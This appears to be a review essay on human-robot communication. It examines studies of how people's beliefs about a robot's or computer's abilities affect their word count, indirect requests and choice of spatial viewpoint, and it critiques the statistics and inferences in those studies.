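Combining requests in one instruction may even help with some problems. Ambiguous references to something in the surroundings caused 51 of the 110 failures of minimal instructions, against 35 of the 106 failures of extended ones. Lukin and colleagues suggest that a second request can clear up the first. For example, a robot told to go through "the door" and photograph a chair can choose the door with a chair behind it. Word count did not predict the kind of miscommunication. Longer instructions that failed were not noticeably less likely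 to fail for lack of information, so the extra words often did not tell the robot what it needed to know.

The largest differences were between individual users. The most talkative averaged 15 words per instruction and the least talkative 4. The share of extended instructions ranged from 2% for one user to 71% for another, although all of them instructed the same kind of robot and had the same list of its abilities. With this much variation between people, an experiment that puts different people in its "simple robot" and "clever robot" groups would need many participants to detect a modest effect of what they believe about the robot.

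Users also filled in a 40-item questionnaire about their trust in the robot after each of the two main trials. Lukin and colleagues thought trust could correlate with word count in either direction. Higher trust went with more words, but the correlation was modest (0.33), and there were too few data to separate it from differences between individuals. The corresponding trend for extended instructions was not statistically significant. The word-count result is some evidence against the idea that people always say more to machines they think are weak.

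Instructions also grew longer with experience, from an average of 6.1 words in training to 7.3 in the first main trial and 8.1 in the second. The share of extended instructions rose from 22% to 30% and then 36%, although the last increase was not statistically reliable. Fischer and Moratz's users did the opposite, breaking their commands into ever smaller pieces. Lukin's users may have asked for more at once because their robot did what they asked about nine times out of ten. But the main trials were also harder than the training, and Lukin and colleagues point out that users pressed for time may combine requests whatever they think of the robot.

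## One robot described as autonomous or as remotely operated

The Bremen robots and the one in Lukin's study differed in what they could do. In *Differences in Interaction Patterns and Perception for Teleoperated and Autonomous Humanoid Robots*, Bennett, Williams and colleagues (2017) used a single robot and varied what they told people about it. They told about half of their 33 participants that the robot was autonomous and the rest that a person was operating it remotely. Participants who believed a person was operating the robot used nearly three times as many words with it.

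Each participant sat in front of a diorama, a miniature of the large room where the learner would work. The diorama and the room both had four quadrants, four boxes labelled with letters and three coloured towers, made of toy bricks in the diorama and of cans in the room. Participants chose how to arrange the diorama. They could move boxes but not stack them, and knock towers over but not shift them. Then they told a learner how to make the room match. They did this once with a human and once with the robot, in an order that varied between participants. Both learners kept to "okay", "yes" and "no" as far as possible, and asked whether there were more instructions when it was unclear if the session had ended.

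A person operated the robot in both groups. The operator wore a suit that made the robot copy each movement, saw through its cameras with a virtual-reality headset and drove its wheeled base with pedals, while a second person chose its phrases. Bennett and colleagues expected people who knew about an operator to assume the robot had a human mind in a clumsier body, and the other group to assume its mind was weaker too.

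The table gives the average number of words participants used, with the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much individuals varied.

| What participants heard about the robot | Words to the robot | Words to the human |
|---|---|---|
| It is autonomous (17 people) | 72.8 (SD 42.8) | 87.4 (SD 46.3) |
| A person operates it (16 people) | 204.9 (SD 181.6) | 101.7 (SD 44.8) |

### The fewest words for the robot on its own

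The autonomous robot received the fewest words of the four, though it should have received the most if people say more to a machine the less they think it understands. The difference between the two robots was statistically significant (p = .008). The two groups used roughly similar numbers of words with the human learner, so the second group wasn't simply more talkative.

It is not as clear that participants thought the autonomous robot was less intelligent. After each session, they rated the learner on several seven-point scales. They rated the robot slightly below the human for understanding (6.3 against 6.8) and capability (6.0 against 6.9), but Bennett and colleagues found no difference in rated understanding between the "autonomous" and "operated" robot.

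This doesn't support the claim. If participants did think the autonomous robot understood less, they still used fewer words with it. If they thought the two robots understood equally well, that opinion can't explain why they said nearly three times as much to one of them. However, participants gave their ratings after the robot had done the task, so their opinions may have been further apart when they started to speak.

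Bennett and colleagues also asked participants whether each learner would have understood three other commands, including "Arrange the blocks like this". The paper's text says participants thought a robot was less likely than a human to understand all three. Its table shows the opposite, with scores of 6.70 for the robot and 2.85 for the human on "Arrange the blocks like this", and doesn't give the scale. The two columns are probably swapped. If so, the human scored high on all three commands and the robot scored lowest on the one that leaves the most for the listener to work out, as one would expect.

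Participants doubted the remotely operated robot as much as the autonomous one on this question, although a human operator would know what "like this" means. Bennett and colleagues infer that the robot's body lowered people's opinion of the person controlling it. Participants may instead have doubted only that the operator could see the diorama well enough through the robot's cameras.

The prediction that people say less to a listener with poor language fits the 73 words better, and in a fetching task people also used fewer words with a robot than with a person. But it doesn't explain why participants said twice as much to the operated robot as to the human learner. Perhaps they imagined an operator who could use extra detail and needed it because the robot was clumsy. The autonomous robot had the same clumsy body but, as far as they knew, no operator who could benefit from a long explanation.

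The second group's instructions may have been longer for a simpler reason. That group also heard that the operator could make the robot say only a limited number of things, and the first group apparently didn't. Krauss and Weinheimer had found that people shorten their descriptions less when the listener can't reply, so this warning alone may have lengthened the instructions. The two descriptions of the robot therefore differed in what they said about its ability to reply, as well as in whether a person operated it.

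### Long talkers and difficult arrangements

People used an average of 205 words with the operated robot, with an SD of 182. Since nobody can use fewer than zero words, a spread that wide means a few people must have said far more than the rest. One or two of them can't account for the whole gap between the two robots, because without the two longest talkers, the other 14 people must still have averaged at least 135 words. Without the four longest talkers, the other 12 could have averaged as few as 100, about what the group used with the human learner. Those four could therefore explain why the operated robot received more words than the human, but not quite all of the difference from the autonomous robot, which received 73.

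Another possible cause is that participants chose their own arrangements, and some arrangements take longer to describe. Participants set up the diorama before they knew whether the next learner would be the human or the robot, although they could probably guess the second time. So they probably didn't plan an easy arrangement for the autonomous robot or a hard one for the operated robot. But with 16 or 17 people in a group, one robot could have been given the harder arrangements by chance.

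Bennett and colleagues tried to correct for this with a complexity score. They added together the total distance the boxes had moved in the diorama (in centimetres), half of each fallen tower's distance from the centre, and the number of groups of boxes that had moved in the same way. Four boxes that all moved one quadrant counter-clockwise, for example, made one group. With this score in the analysis, the difference between the two robots was weaker but still significant, with a reported p-value of .02.

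This correction may be unreliable. The printed test statistic would give a p-value of about .04, which doesn't match the one reported, and it may test the robot's description and the complexity score together. The score is also a poor guide to how many words an arrangement needs. "Move box D to quadrant 3" is the same length however far the box travels, and turning a box on the spot seems to add little or nothing to the score, even though it needs its own instruction.

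Participants who had taught the operated robot also rated that arrangement as more complex than the others, at 4.0 out of 7 compared with 2.5 to 2.9. The arrangements may have been harder, or they may equally have seemed more complex because participants had spent 200 words explaining them.

A single experiment with 33 students and university employees is limited evidence, and other findings may point the other way. *Can you pass that tool?* (Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2009 experiment in which participants gave more commands to robots with artificial voices than to robots with humanlike speech. More commands needn't mean more words, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the general claim that people say less to robots that seem more machinelike. The finding from Bennett and colleagues is better used as a counterexample to the rule that people say more to machines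 they think less capable than as evidence that people say less to them.

### "Could you...?"

An *indirect request* has a literal meaning that differs from what the speaker wants. "Could you move the box?" is literally a question about ability, so a listener who takes it that way might say yes without moving the box. Someone who thinks a robot takes her literally would do better to say "Move the box", which is also shorter.

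Bennett and colleagues expected people to make fewer indirect requests to robots than to humans. They found no reliable difference in the share of instructions that were indirect, and they conclude that people are equally polite to humans, autonomous robots and remotely operated robots. But the number of people who made at least one indirect request looks less equal. Of the 17 people told the robot was autonomous, 12 made an indirect request to the human but only five made one to the robot. Of the 16 told it was remotely operated, eight made one to the human and nine to the robot. This difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .053).

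Zhang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the rates are similar, but with so few people, the lack of a reliable difference doesn't establish that they are the same. People may well have been less polite when they thought nobody was operating the robot. However, that can't explain much of the 132-word difference in word counts, because "could you" adds only two words to an instruction.

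Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) reported that people tend to phrase instructions to robots indirectly, especially in settings with established social conventions. Williams, Thames and colleagues (2018), in *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!*, then varied both the setting and what the robot could understand. Their 49 participants either ordered three courses from a robot waiter or told a robot to knock down three towers of cans. A hidden person controlled the robot. In half of the sessions it carried out indirect requests. In the other half it took them literally, answering "Could you...?" by confirming that it could, and "I need..." by thanking the participant for sharing an interesting fact. In all sessions it obeyed direct commands, and even a bare noun such as "salad".

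On average, 75% of a participant's task-related utterances were indirect in the restaurant, compared with 16% in the tower task. The median participant made only indirect requests to the robot that understood them. With the robot that took requests literally, the median share of indirect utterances was still 40%, and participants needed a median of six utterances for the three orders, compared with four with the other robot.

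One customer of the literal waiter made eleven polite, indirect requests for a glass of water, including "Can I have one water?", "May you please bring me one water?" and, later, "So can you do it?" The waiter kept confirming that it could. Finally the customer tried "My order is water". This worked, and the customer ordered everything else the same way ("My order is two cakes"). The word "water" alone would have been enough from the start.

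Williams and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer indirect requests even when the robot clearly couldn't understand them. They don't think their results support this, because people who knew about the limitation from the start might never have made an indirect request. When asked what they would do differently next time, seven participants said they would be more direct. All seven had dealt with the literal robot, and one complained that it "gets confused when I talk like a normal casual person".

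The 2018 paper instead proposes that, where conventions are strong, people may choose a phrase because it is appropriate rather than because they expect it to work. If so, an indirect request is poor evidence of what the speaker thinks the robot can understand. A customer may say "Can I have some water?" to a waiter she thinks is very stupid, because that is how people order water. The conventions also vary between cultures. *Fresh Start* (Wen, Hanson and colleagues, 2023) notes that these findings hold mainly for English speakers in western countries, and not for people talking to robots in Korean.

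### Movements timed in seconds

One participant who believed that a person was operating the robot told it to turn right 90 degrees, go forward "point-two-five seconds", turn right again and push the box "point-two seconds". Fischer and Moratz's ranking would class these as path instructions, which people gave the Bremen robot when they thought it couldn't handle a goal. This participant used them even though he thought a human would be interpreting them. Perhaps hearing that a person was operating the robot made him think of driving it. If others in his group did the same, some of their 205 words came from splitting the task into small steps, but the totals don't show how many.

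Another participant instructed the supposedly autonomous robot very differently, asking it to move a box to another quadrant, adjusting the position twice and then having it knock over two towers. Every request named a result and left the movements to the robot. The exchange took 73 words, the group's average.

The man who had timed the robot's movements then taught the human learner, and told this person to move a box towards the wall for "point-two seconds". Bennett and colleagues find it concerning that low-level language can carry over from a robot to a human teammate. He did stop steering the learner's body, and instead said which box to move and in which direction. But he still gave distances in seconds, which are not much use to someone who doesn't know how fast to walk.

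This is one man's behaviour, and Bennett and colleagues report no effect of the order in which participants met the robot and the human. Wen and colleagues tested carry-over with 69 participants. Each passed ten food orders to a robot called Pepper and, after each order, told one of two human colleagues where to deliver it. Each participant had to begin every instruction to the robot with one of three phrases.

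| Required opening | Indirect requests to the robot | "Please" in instructions to humans |
|---|---|---|
| "Excuse me Pepper" | 74% | 29% |
| "Hey Pepper" | 68% | 14% |
| "Pepper, please" | 27% | 46% |

People made indirect requests to the robot much less often when they had to open with "Pepper, please", probably because a command follows "please" more naturally than a question does. This didn't carry over to humans. All three groups phrased between 74% and 86% of their instructions to humans indirectly, and the data were nearly five times as likely if the opening had no effect on this as if it had one. Saying "please" did seem to carry over, since people who had to say it to the robot also said it more often to humans than the "Hey Pepper" group did. The evidence for that is moderate, and the overall comparison of the three groups was inconclusive.

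In an earlier experiment by the same group, people typed to their partners online, and indirectness carried over too. Wen and colleagues suggest that people may be so consistently polite face to face that the robot's influence doesn't show. Their sessions lasted only five to seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about people who give a machine orders every day.

The required openings also show that people can change how they phrase a request without changing their opinion of the machine. In *Excuse Me, Robot* (Williams, Grollman and colleagues, 2020), 30 students gave four food orders to the same kind of robot. Those who had to start with "Excuse me" made 3.7 indirect requests on average, against 2.3 for those who had to start with "Hey", yet the two groups rated the robot's competence almost identically. The evidence that their requests differed was weak, and the 2023 experiment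 found no difference between these two openings. But "Pepper, please" had a strong effect in that experiment, and nobody had told those participants that their robot was less capable.

When the same people instruct both a robot and a human, carry-over makes their instructions to the two more alike. This would tend to hide a difference between partners, so carry-over can't explain why people who believed an operator was controlling the robot used twice as many words with it as with the human.

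## Fetching an object: fewer words for the robot than for the person

Someone who wants a robot to fetch a book can describe the route to it ("Go to the room on your right and go straight ahead") or its location ("The book is in the room on your right"). Both examples come from Carlson's *Older adults don't speak 'robot,' study finds*, a short account of an experiment in which 64 older adults asked either a robot or a man called Brian to fetch things in a simulated home. They used fewer words with the robot, as people also did with Bennett's autonomous robot. But when other people tried to follow the descriptions, the ones meant for the robot worked about half as often as the ones meant for Brian.

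### The robot and Brian in the hallway

Carlson, Skubic and colleagues (2014), in *Strategies for Human-Driven Robot Comprehension of Spatial Descriptions by Older Adults*, collected these requests to build a robot that could fetch things for elderly people. Each participant (average age 76) explored a virtual house with an experimenter's help until she found a particular object on a table in the living room or the bedroom. She then returned to the hallway between the two rooms, where an avatar of the robot or of Brian stood facing her, so that her right was the avatar's left. There she described either how to find the object or where it was, as the researchers had asked. She did this for eight objects. Each combination of listener and question had 16 speakers.

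Huo, a member of the group, summarizes the results in a 2017 dissertation, *Spatial Language Driven Robot*. Participants preferred to use fewer words with the robot than with Brian. They preferred to describe directions from their own viewpoint when speaking to the robot and, when speaking to Brian, from his. Participants asked how to find the object gave routes to both listeners. Those asked for its location were more likely to describe the place to the robot and a route to Brian. This last difference comes from only 32 people, and it doesn't show that people generally prefer to give robots places and humans routes.

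A place description leaves the listener to find the way, so these speakers left more to the robot than to Brian. They may have trusted it to know the house, or they may just have wanted to get the request over with. Carlson's short account describes older people as "tongue-tied" with robots, but also as preferring more streamlined communication with them. Either difficulty in speaking or a preference for brevity would lower the word count.

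The group also recorded younger adults in the same house. According to the project's report to the US National Science Foundation, which Grantome reproduces, the older adults used fewer words, modifiers and reference objects than the younger ones, and named rooms more often. This is a little surprising, because *Referential Production Across the Adult Lifespan* notes that earlier research had found that older adults over-specify more than younger ones. Most of that research used simple displays, while Carlson's participants had to describe a table in a room they had already left, which may have made extra detail harder to give. Age can't explain why they said less to the robot than to Brian, though, since all 64 were older adults.

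### Finding the object from the description

In most of the experiments so far, nobody checked whether the instructions would have worked. In *Assessing the effectiveness of older adults' spatial descriptions in a fetch task*, Carlson, Skubic and colleagues (2013) checked by giving older adults' descriptions to 64 younger adults. They picked two descriptions at random from each older speaker and removed the name of the object. Each younger adult first watched a video tour of the house without the objects in it. They then started where the avatar had stood, listened to a description, walked through the virtual house and named the object they thought the speaker had meant. Each did this twice, once for each room. There were eight tables with three objects on each.

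| Descriptions | Attempts that reached the right table |
|---|---|
| Saying where the object was | 61% |
| Saying how to find it | 42% |
| Meant for Brian | 67% |
| Meant for the robot | 36% |
| Guessing | 12.5% |

The "where" descriptions were shorter than the "how" descriptions and worked better, but the descriptions for the robot were shorter than those for Brian and worked worse. Word count alone would therefore not have shown which descriptions worked better.

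The first result probably stems from what the words referred to. "Where" descriptions mentioned more rooms, doors and walls, which stay the same whichever way the finder is facing. "How" descriptions contained more spatial terms such as "right", and a finder who takes a wrong turn at the start of a route will follow the rest in the wrong room.

Carlson and colleagues suspect that the speaker's viewpoint made the descriptions given to the robot less successful. The type of description can't explain the difference, because the robot received more place descriptions than Brian did, which should have helped. A finder who stands where the robot stood and hears "the room on the right" will probably turn to her own right. If the speaker meant his own right, she ends up in the living room instead of the bedroom. Suppose that this happened with 46% of the robot's descriptions and never with Brian's,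 and that they were otherwise equally good. Success would then fall from 67% to 36%, which is the whole difference. This is only an illustration, but it shows that a single ambiguous word could reduce success as much as leaving out a lot of detail. Huo also calls the differences in wording between the two listeners very subtle, which fits a few misread directions better than descriptions that lacked half of what the finder needed.

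The finders were people, so their results show only that the descriptions meant for the robot were poor instructions for a person standing in its place, not whether the speakers gave too little detail for a robot. A robot programmed to take "right" from the speaker's viewpoint would have gone to the correct room. The project later tested a real robot that could recognize furniture. The report on Grantome gives its success rate as 78% in a real room after the researchers had moved the furniture somewhat, so a description needn't be exact for a machine to use it. That figure covers the whole system and doesn't separate routes from places.

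Finders who reached the right table still had to choose among three objects, and speakers had rarely mentioned what lay next to the one they wanted. When finders were scored on choosing the right object, "where" descriptions were no longer reliably better than "how" descriptions, although descriptions for Brian were still better than those for the robot. The descriptions lacked enough detail because the researchers had deleted the object's name, and a person who asks for "the book" doesn't need to add that it is beside the lamp.

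### Whose left and right

People may treat viewpoint differently when they instruct a robot rather than a person. To compare the two, Li, Scalise and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial References and Perspective in Natural Language Instructions for Collaborative Manipulation*, showed 120 people pictures online of a table with 15 coloured blocks and a silhouetted figure on the far side, and asked them to type an instruction telling the figure which block to pick up. Half the participants read that the figure was a human and half that it was a robot, but the pictures were identical.

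Li and colleagues analysed 1,400 instructions and found practically no difference in length, with 14.9 words for the human and 14.4 for the robot. "Please" was rare, at 6.1% for the human and 3.2% for the robot. Participants explicitly took their partner's viewpoint, as in "the block on your left", in 28.1% of instructions to the human and 20.6% of those to the robot.

This agrees with Carlson's result on viewpoint but not on length. The difference in viewpoint is less certain than its p-value of .001 suggests, because the test treated every instruction as independent although each person wrote about 12. If each person kept to one viewpoint throughout, the percentages would amount to about 17 people out of 60 against 12 out of 60, a difference chance could easily produce.

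Participants wrote "my left" in only 15 of the 1,400 instructions. In 32%, they wrote something like "to the left of the yellow block" without saying whose left they meant. Li and colleagues then had ten new people try to follow each instruction. These people chose the correct block 62% of the time when the viewpoint was unclear, only slightly more often (66%) when it was explicitly the partner's ("your left"), and 80% of the time when the instruction didn't depend on viewpoint ("closest to you"). Instructions that avoided left and right also took about a third less time to follow than the others. This fits the success of Carlson's place descriptions, which relied more on rooms and walls.

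The raters also counted how many blocks each instruction could refer to if the reader made no inferences. More than a third of the instructions fitted more than one block. Li and colleagues didn't compare instructions for the robot with those for the person on this measure, or on how well people could follow them, so nobody knows whether the large gap Carlson found between listeners would also appear when people ask for blocks on a table.

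Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Regard Robots as Human-Like Social Partners?*, found no difference between listeners. They asked 64 students in Nanjing to describe which of four identical objects, such as hammers, they wanted. The partner was imaginary, shown on screen only as the word "robot" or "collaborator". In the trials that counted, the partner was at right angles to the student, so what was in front of one was to the left or right of the other.

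The students mostly took their partner's viewpoint, averaging 0.73 on a scale from −1 (always their own) to 1 (always the partner's). They used their own viewpoint more when it let them say "in front" or "behind", which is easier than "left" or "right", so they adjusted to the effort each viewpoint took. But they adjusted in the same way for human and robot partners, and their descriptions for robots were neither longer nor more redundant than those for humans.

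Xiao and colleagues also measured the students' social skills with part of a questionnaire on autistic traits. Students with better social skills were less likely to take a human partner's viewpoint (a correlation of −0.51), but there was no reliable link when the partner was a robot (0.24). The researchers suggest that socially skilled students treated the imaginary human as a real partner who could share the work, and so left some of it to him. They conclude that people think robots can understand spatial descriptions but do not regard them as social partners.

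The two correlations differ by more than chance would easily produce, even with only 32 students in each group. The explanation is more speculative. Xiao and colleagues mention another possibility, that people with weaker social skills have experienced more rejection and try harder to see things from the other side.

A second correlation may show the reverse pattern. Students who tended to attribute human qualities to things such as the wind took the robot's viewpoint less often (−0.42), but there was no clear link for human partners (−0.09). The proposed explanation is that these students thought the robot more capable and left more of the work to it. In groups of this size, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the trait matters only for robots.

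### Task, year, age or ability

Unlike the people who steered the Bremen robot step by step, the older adults in Carlson's study took their own viewpoint instead of the robot's, and when they had to say where something was, they tended to describe the place instead of the movements.

| Study | Speakers | Robot | Words, compared with a person | Viewpoint with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Moratz | 15 people, typing | real; replied "error" | no human listener | the robot's |
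| Carlson and colleagues | 64 older adults, speaking | avatar in a virtual house | fewer | mostly the speaker's |
| Li and colleagues | 120 people online, typing | silhouette | about the same | the robot's less often than a human's |
| Xiao and colleagues | 64 students, speaking | a word on a screen | about the same | mostly the robot's |

The task can explain much of why people describe places in some studies and movements in others. Carlson's group explicitly asked for a route or a place, and everyone asked for a route gave one, regardless of the listener. Fischer and Moratz's participants had to get a robot to move, a task that may itself prompt movement commands. In *Comparing Spoken Language Route Instructions for Robots across Environment Representations*, Marge and Rudnicky found that people giving close-range route instructions generally preferred to include distances. Whether people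 saw a diagram, a virtual scene or a real one appeared to matter less. The virtual house is therefore probably not the main reason Carlson's participants didn't steer the listener.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that speakers' choice of viewpoint may have changed between the early studies and the later ones because technical progress and science fiction raised people's expectations of robots. On this account, speakers once took a weak robot's viewpoint to spare it the effort of working out their left and right, but would now expect a more capable robot to do this itself. If so, the students in the Nanjing study, the latest of the four, should have been the least likely to take the robot's viewpoint, but they mostly took it. This may be because their partner was imaginary. *Perspective taking in language* reviews experiments from the 1990s in which Michael Schober found that speakers take an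 imaginary partner's viewpoint more often than a real one's, perhaps because a partner who can't answer can't correct a misunderstanding.

Age may have contributed to the brevity of the descriptions in Carlson's study, but Li's result, if it holds up, means that people don't have to be old to take a robot's viewpoint less than a person's. Carlson's group had another reason to expect older people to be less accommodating, because earlier research had found that older people reacted negatively to robots. Someone who dislikes a robot may say less to it and not bother to imagine the scene from its viewpoint, whatever she thinks it can understand.

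The remaining factor is the robot's apparent ability, which matters most for the partner model. As Huo points out, Brian and the robot differed in appearance as well as in what speakers may have inferred about their capabilities, and the experiment can't separate the two. The Bremen and virtual-house studies also differed in language, country, robot and the presence of feedback. Only Xiao and colleagues compared what speakers thought of their partner with the viewpoint they took. The students rated the robot less humanlike than the human but about equally intelligent, and none of these ratings predicted whose left and right the students used.

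## Left and right with an old-fashioned and a modern computer

Loy and Demberg (2023) argue in *Perspective Taking Reflects Beliefs About Partner Sophistication* that people now expect computers to do more of the work of communicating than people expected around 2011. Participants in their experiments received instructions but gave none, so the results apply to instructors only by analogy.

In a typical trial, a participant sees a round table from above on her screen, with her own figure at the bottom edge and her partner's opposite. Two identical staplers lie between them, one on each side, and a voice asks for "the stapler on the left". Either stapler fits, because her left is her partner's right. If she drags the one on her own left to her partner, her response is egocentric, and if she drags the other one, it is othercentric. She can hear but not speak, so she can't ask which one her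 partner meant. Once she has handed one over, the next set of objects appears.

An egocentric response may reflect a high opinion of the partner rather than a lack of consideration. One of them has to imagine the table from the other's side, either the partner before speaking or the participant after listening. The participant can take "left" to mean her own left if she thinks her partner has already done this for her, but she has to do it herself if she doubts that her partner could.

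Other experiments also suggest that people interpret a sentence according to what they think of the speaker. *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* describes a 2021 experiment by Ip and Papafragou. When a native speaker said less than she should have, people thought she did so deliberately and trusted her less. They were more lenient with a non-native speaker who didn't know the language well.

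### Opposite results ten years apart

Duran, Dale and Kreuz (2011) used a similar task in *Listeners invest in an assumed other's perspective despite cognitive cost*. Participants who thought their partner was a computer simulation were more likely to consistently take the partner's viewpoint than those who thought it was a real person online. According to Loy and Demberg, 52% of those who thought it was a computer did so, and another 9% mixed the two viewpoints.

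Taking the partner's viewpoint was harder, and people who did so responded more slowly the further round the table their partner sat. Dale, Galati and colleagues (2018), in *Interacting Timescales in Perspective-Taking*, cite the experiment as evidence that people can take another's viewpoint every time, even when using their own is measurably easier.

Duran and colleagues explained the result by the principle of least collaborative effort, saying that the participant did the computer's share of the work because the computer couldn't. *Pooling the ground*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that a live partner could take the participant's viewpoint if necessary and ask a clarifying question.

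Loy and Demberg ran their first two experiments in June and September 2021 with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants believed their partner was either another worker or a computer program, but they all heard recordings, with a woman's voice for the person and a synthetic voice for the computer. Six of the 48 requests were like the one for the stapler, with the partner sitting opposite. In six more, the partner made the same kind of request from the participant's side of the table. Most of the other requests could refer to only one object. The first experiment used "left" and "right", and the second used "front" and "back".

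The table shows how many people consistently took one viewpoint when their partner sat opposite, including those in the third experiment, which compared two computers. The other participants mixed viewpoints.

| Experiment | Supposed partner | Own viewpoint | Partner's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: left and right | person (134 people) | 81% | 13% |
| 1: left and right | computer (140) | 89% | 9% |
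| 2: front and back | person (99) | 8% | 86% |
| 2: front and back | computer (121) | 31% | 64% |
| 3: both | basic computer (138) | 38% | 22% |
| 3: both | modern computer (146) | 60% | 13% |

In the first two experiments, participants took their own viewpoint more often with the supposed computer, the opposite of what Duran and colleagues had found. (One sentence in the paper reverses the direction, but the paper's results and conclusion match the direction given here.) But in the first experiment, the difference in the number of egocentric people narrowly missed significance (p = .06), and the difference in othercentric people could easily be due to chance. The second experiment showed a much clearer difference of 23 percentage points.

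Loy and Demberg had already reported both experiments in 2022, in *Partner effects and individual differences on perspective taking*. They later excluded 21 people from the second experiment for apparently confusing "front" and "back", but this changed no percentage by more than about three points.

The words in the request mattered far more than the partner. When the partner was supposedly a person, 81% of participants were egocentric for "left" and "right", but 8% were for "front" and "back". *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that telling what is in front of somebody only requires following their line of sight, while working out their left requires mentally rotating the scene. Duran and colleagues used both kinds of request, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those from either of these experiments.

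### A basic computer and a modern one

Loy and Demberg ran their third experiment in May 2022 and analysed the responses of 284 people, all aged 35 or over. Half of them saw an old-fashioned start-up window and heard a crude synthetic voice introduce itself as their partner. The others saw an up-to-date window and heard the computer voice from the first two experiments. The group with the modern computer contained about 20 percentage points more egocentric people, and the effect of the partner on individual responses was also significant (p = .01). (The paper prints 56% for the modern computer instead of 60%, apparently because it divides by everyone assigned to that computer, including people it later excluded.)

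Loy and Demberg attribute the reversal since 2011 to rising expectations of machines, much as Xiao and colleagues did for the change in speakers' viewpoint with robots. In the third experiment, the modern-looking computer seemed more capable than the basic one, so participants expected it to have spoken from their viewpoint. This result also agrees with the finding that people reuse a basic computer's words more than an advanced one's, since in both cases they adapt more to the machine that seems less capable.

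This study is good evidence that how a computer appears to people affects whose viewpoint they take. But it compared two computers at one point in time, so it doesn't show that expectations have risen since 2011. That claim depends on comparing the first two experiments with Duran's.

The claim also assumes that people in 2021 expected a computer to do more of the work than a person would, because they were more egocentric with the computer. If they had only come to think that computers were as good as people at taking a viewpoint, they should have responded to both in the same way. Loy and Demberg accept this and suggest that their participants saw computers as the more proficient collaborators.

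That is a surprisingly high opinion of a computer in 2021. People may instead expect machines to be designed around the user. A satnav always gives left and right from the driver's viewpoint, and drivers can expect this without thinking the satnav is intelligent. An egocentric response could then reflect what someone thinks computers are for rather than how capable she thinks they are. This could also explain the result of the third experiment, if a modern program seems better designed for its user than an old one.

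Another result from the 2022 paper also gives some reason to doubt the claim. In a separate experiment, 180 people did nearly the same task as in the basic and modern comparison, but with a computer that Loy and Demberg presented as neither basic nor modern. Only 38% of them were consistently egocentric, the same share as with the basic computer. If people had come to expect a lot of computers in general, their responses to this computer should have been closer to those for the modern one. The samples came from different websites and had different age limits, so the comparison is only rough.

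In that experiment, people with better spatial orientation also took the computer's viewpoint more often, while social skills made no clear difference. *Individual Differences in Spatial Orientation Modulate Perspective Taking in Listeners* also links responding from one's own viewpoint to poor spatial orientation. Some participants may have taken their own viewpoint because they found it hard to mentally rotate the table, whatever they thought of the computer.

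### Other explanations for the reversal

In Duran's experiment, 20 trials, half of the total, involved different viewpoints. Loy and Demberg had far fewer such trials because they added fillers to keep participants from noticing what the experiment was about. They acknowledge that this may have made people more egocentric overall, but see no reason for it to have affected the two partners differently.

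The two studies may have produced opposite results in the same year because participants met the ambiguity more often in one than in the other. A participant who doesn't notice that "the stapler on the left" is ambiguous will probably just take the one on her left, without considering who should do the work. In the study with many fillers, people may have been more likely to notice the ambiguity if they thought a real person was across the table. Duran's participants met the problem so often that nearly all of them must have noticed it, and they could then decide what a computer was capable of.

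Another difference is that Loy and Demberg gave the computer a synthetic voice, whereas Duran and colleagues only told participants who their partner was. Loy and Demberg argue that the voice might strengthen the effect of the partner but couldn't reverse it. That holds only if the voice and the label work in the same direction. An artificial voice might make people forget that their partner has a viewpoint, while the label "computer" makes them think it needs help. However, participants gave fewer egocentric responses with the cruder voice in the third experiment, which is evidence against this idea. The start-up window changed along with the voice, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

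The exclusions may also have skewed the results towards taking the human partner's viewpoint. In the first experiment, Loy and Demberg excluded 175 people who doubted that their partner or the interaction was genuine. Their questions about this were aimed at people who supposedly had a human partner, so that group may well have lost more people than the 134 it kept. Those who stayed readily believed in a stranger at the other end, and they may also be readier than most to take a stranger's viewpoint. The computer group had no comparable filter. But Duran and colleagues asked similar questions and still found the opposite effect, and the third experiment had no human partner, so the exclusions can't be the whole explanation.

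Participants also responded to the supposed computer faster, by more than a third in the first experiment and about a fifth in the second. Loy and Demberg thought this might be because egocentric responses are quicker, but accounting for that didn't change the gap in the first experiment. Perhaps people hurried more with a computer and so gave less thought to its viewpoint. Haste doesn't explain the third experiment, in which participants slowed down more with the modern computer than with the basic one when the computer was opposite them.

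If the partner affects whose viewpoint people take, the effect should appear when the two sit opposite each other and disappear when they sit side by side, where there is only one sensible answer. None of the three experiments found this statistical interaction between partner and viewpoint, but that objection is less serious than it looks. The analysis compares odds, and nearly everyone chose correctly when sitting side by side. A rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 33% to 50%, so a tiny change in accuracy can hide the interaction. The percentages in the table avoid this problem because they come only from trials with the partner opposite. They show a clear difference in the share of egocentric people in the second and third experiments, but not quite in the first.

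Loy and Demberg limited the third experiment to older participants because they assumed that younger adults wouldn't recognize an outdated computer. That is sensible for testing whether the contrast between the computers has any effect. But the participants in the first experiment were 36 on average and as young as 20, so many would have been too young for the third, and its result may not apply to them. If people's expectations come from the machines they grew up with, younger adults might expect a lot even from the basic computer.

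### What a study of instructors would need

An experimenter could test the same idea on instructors by reversing the roles. The participant would know which stapler she needed and would have to tell a partner across the table. If she trusts a modern computer to work out whose left she means, she may say "the left one" and mean her own left. With a basic computer, she might say "the one on your left", or avoid left and right by saying "the one nearest the clock". The trusting instructor would use fewer words, but would under-specify if the computer couldn't work out her viewpoint.

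The analogy is imperfect because a listener has to guess what her partner has already done, whereas an instructor has to predict what her partner will do next. Speakers may also take on some of the work even when they don't doubt their partner. According to the subtitle of *The Division of Labor in Communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2021), speakers help listeners "account for asymmetries in visual perspective".

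The study would have to vary the start-up window and the voice separately, and include a human partner and adults of all ages. It should also vary whether the partner can reply. It would need to report results for left and right separately from those for front and back, since the choice of words made such a large difference to listeners.

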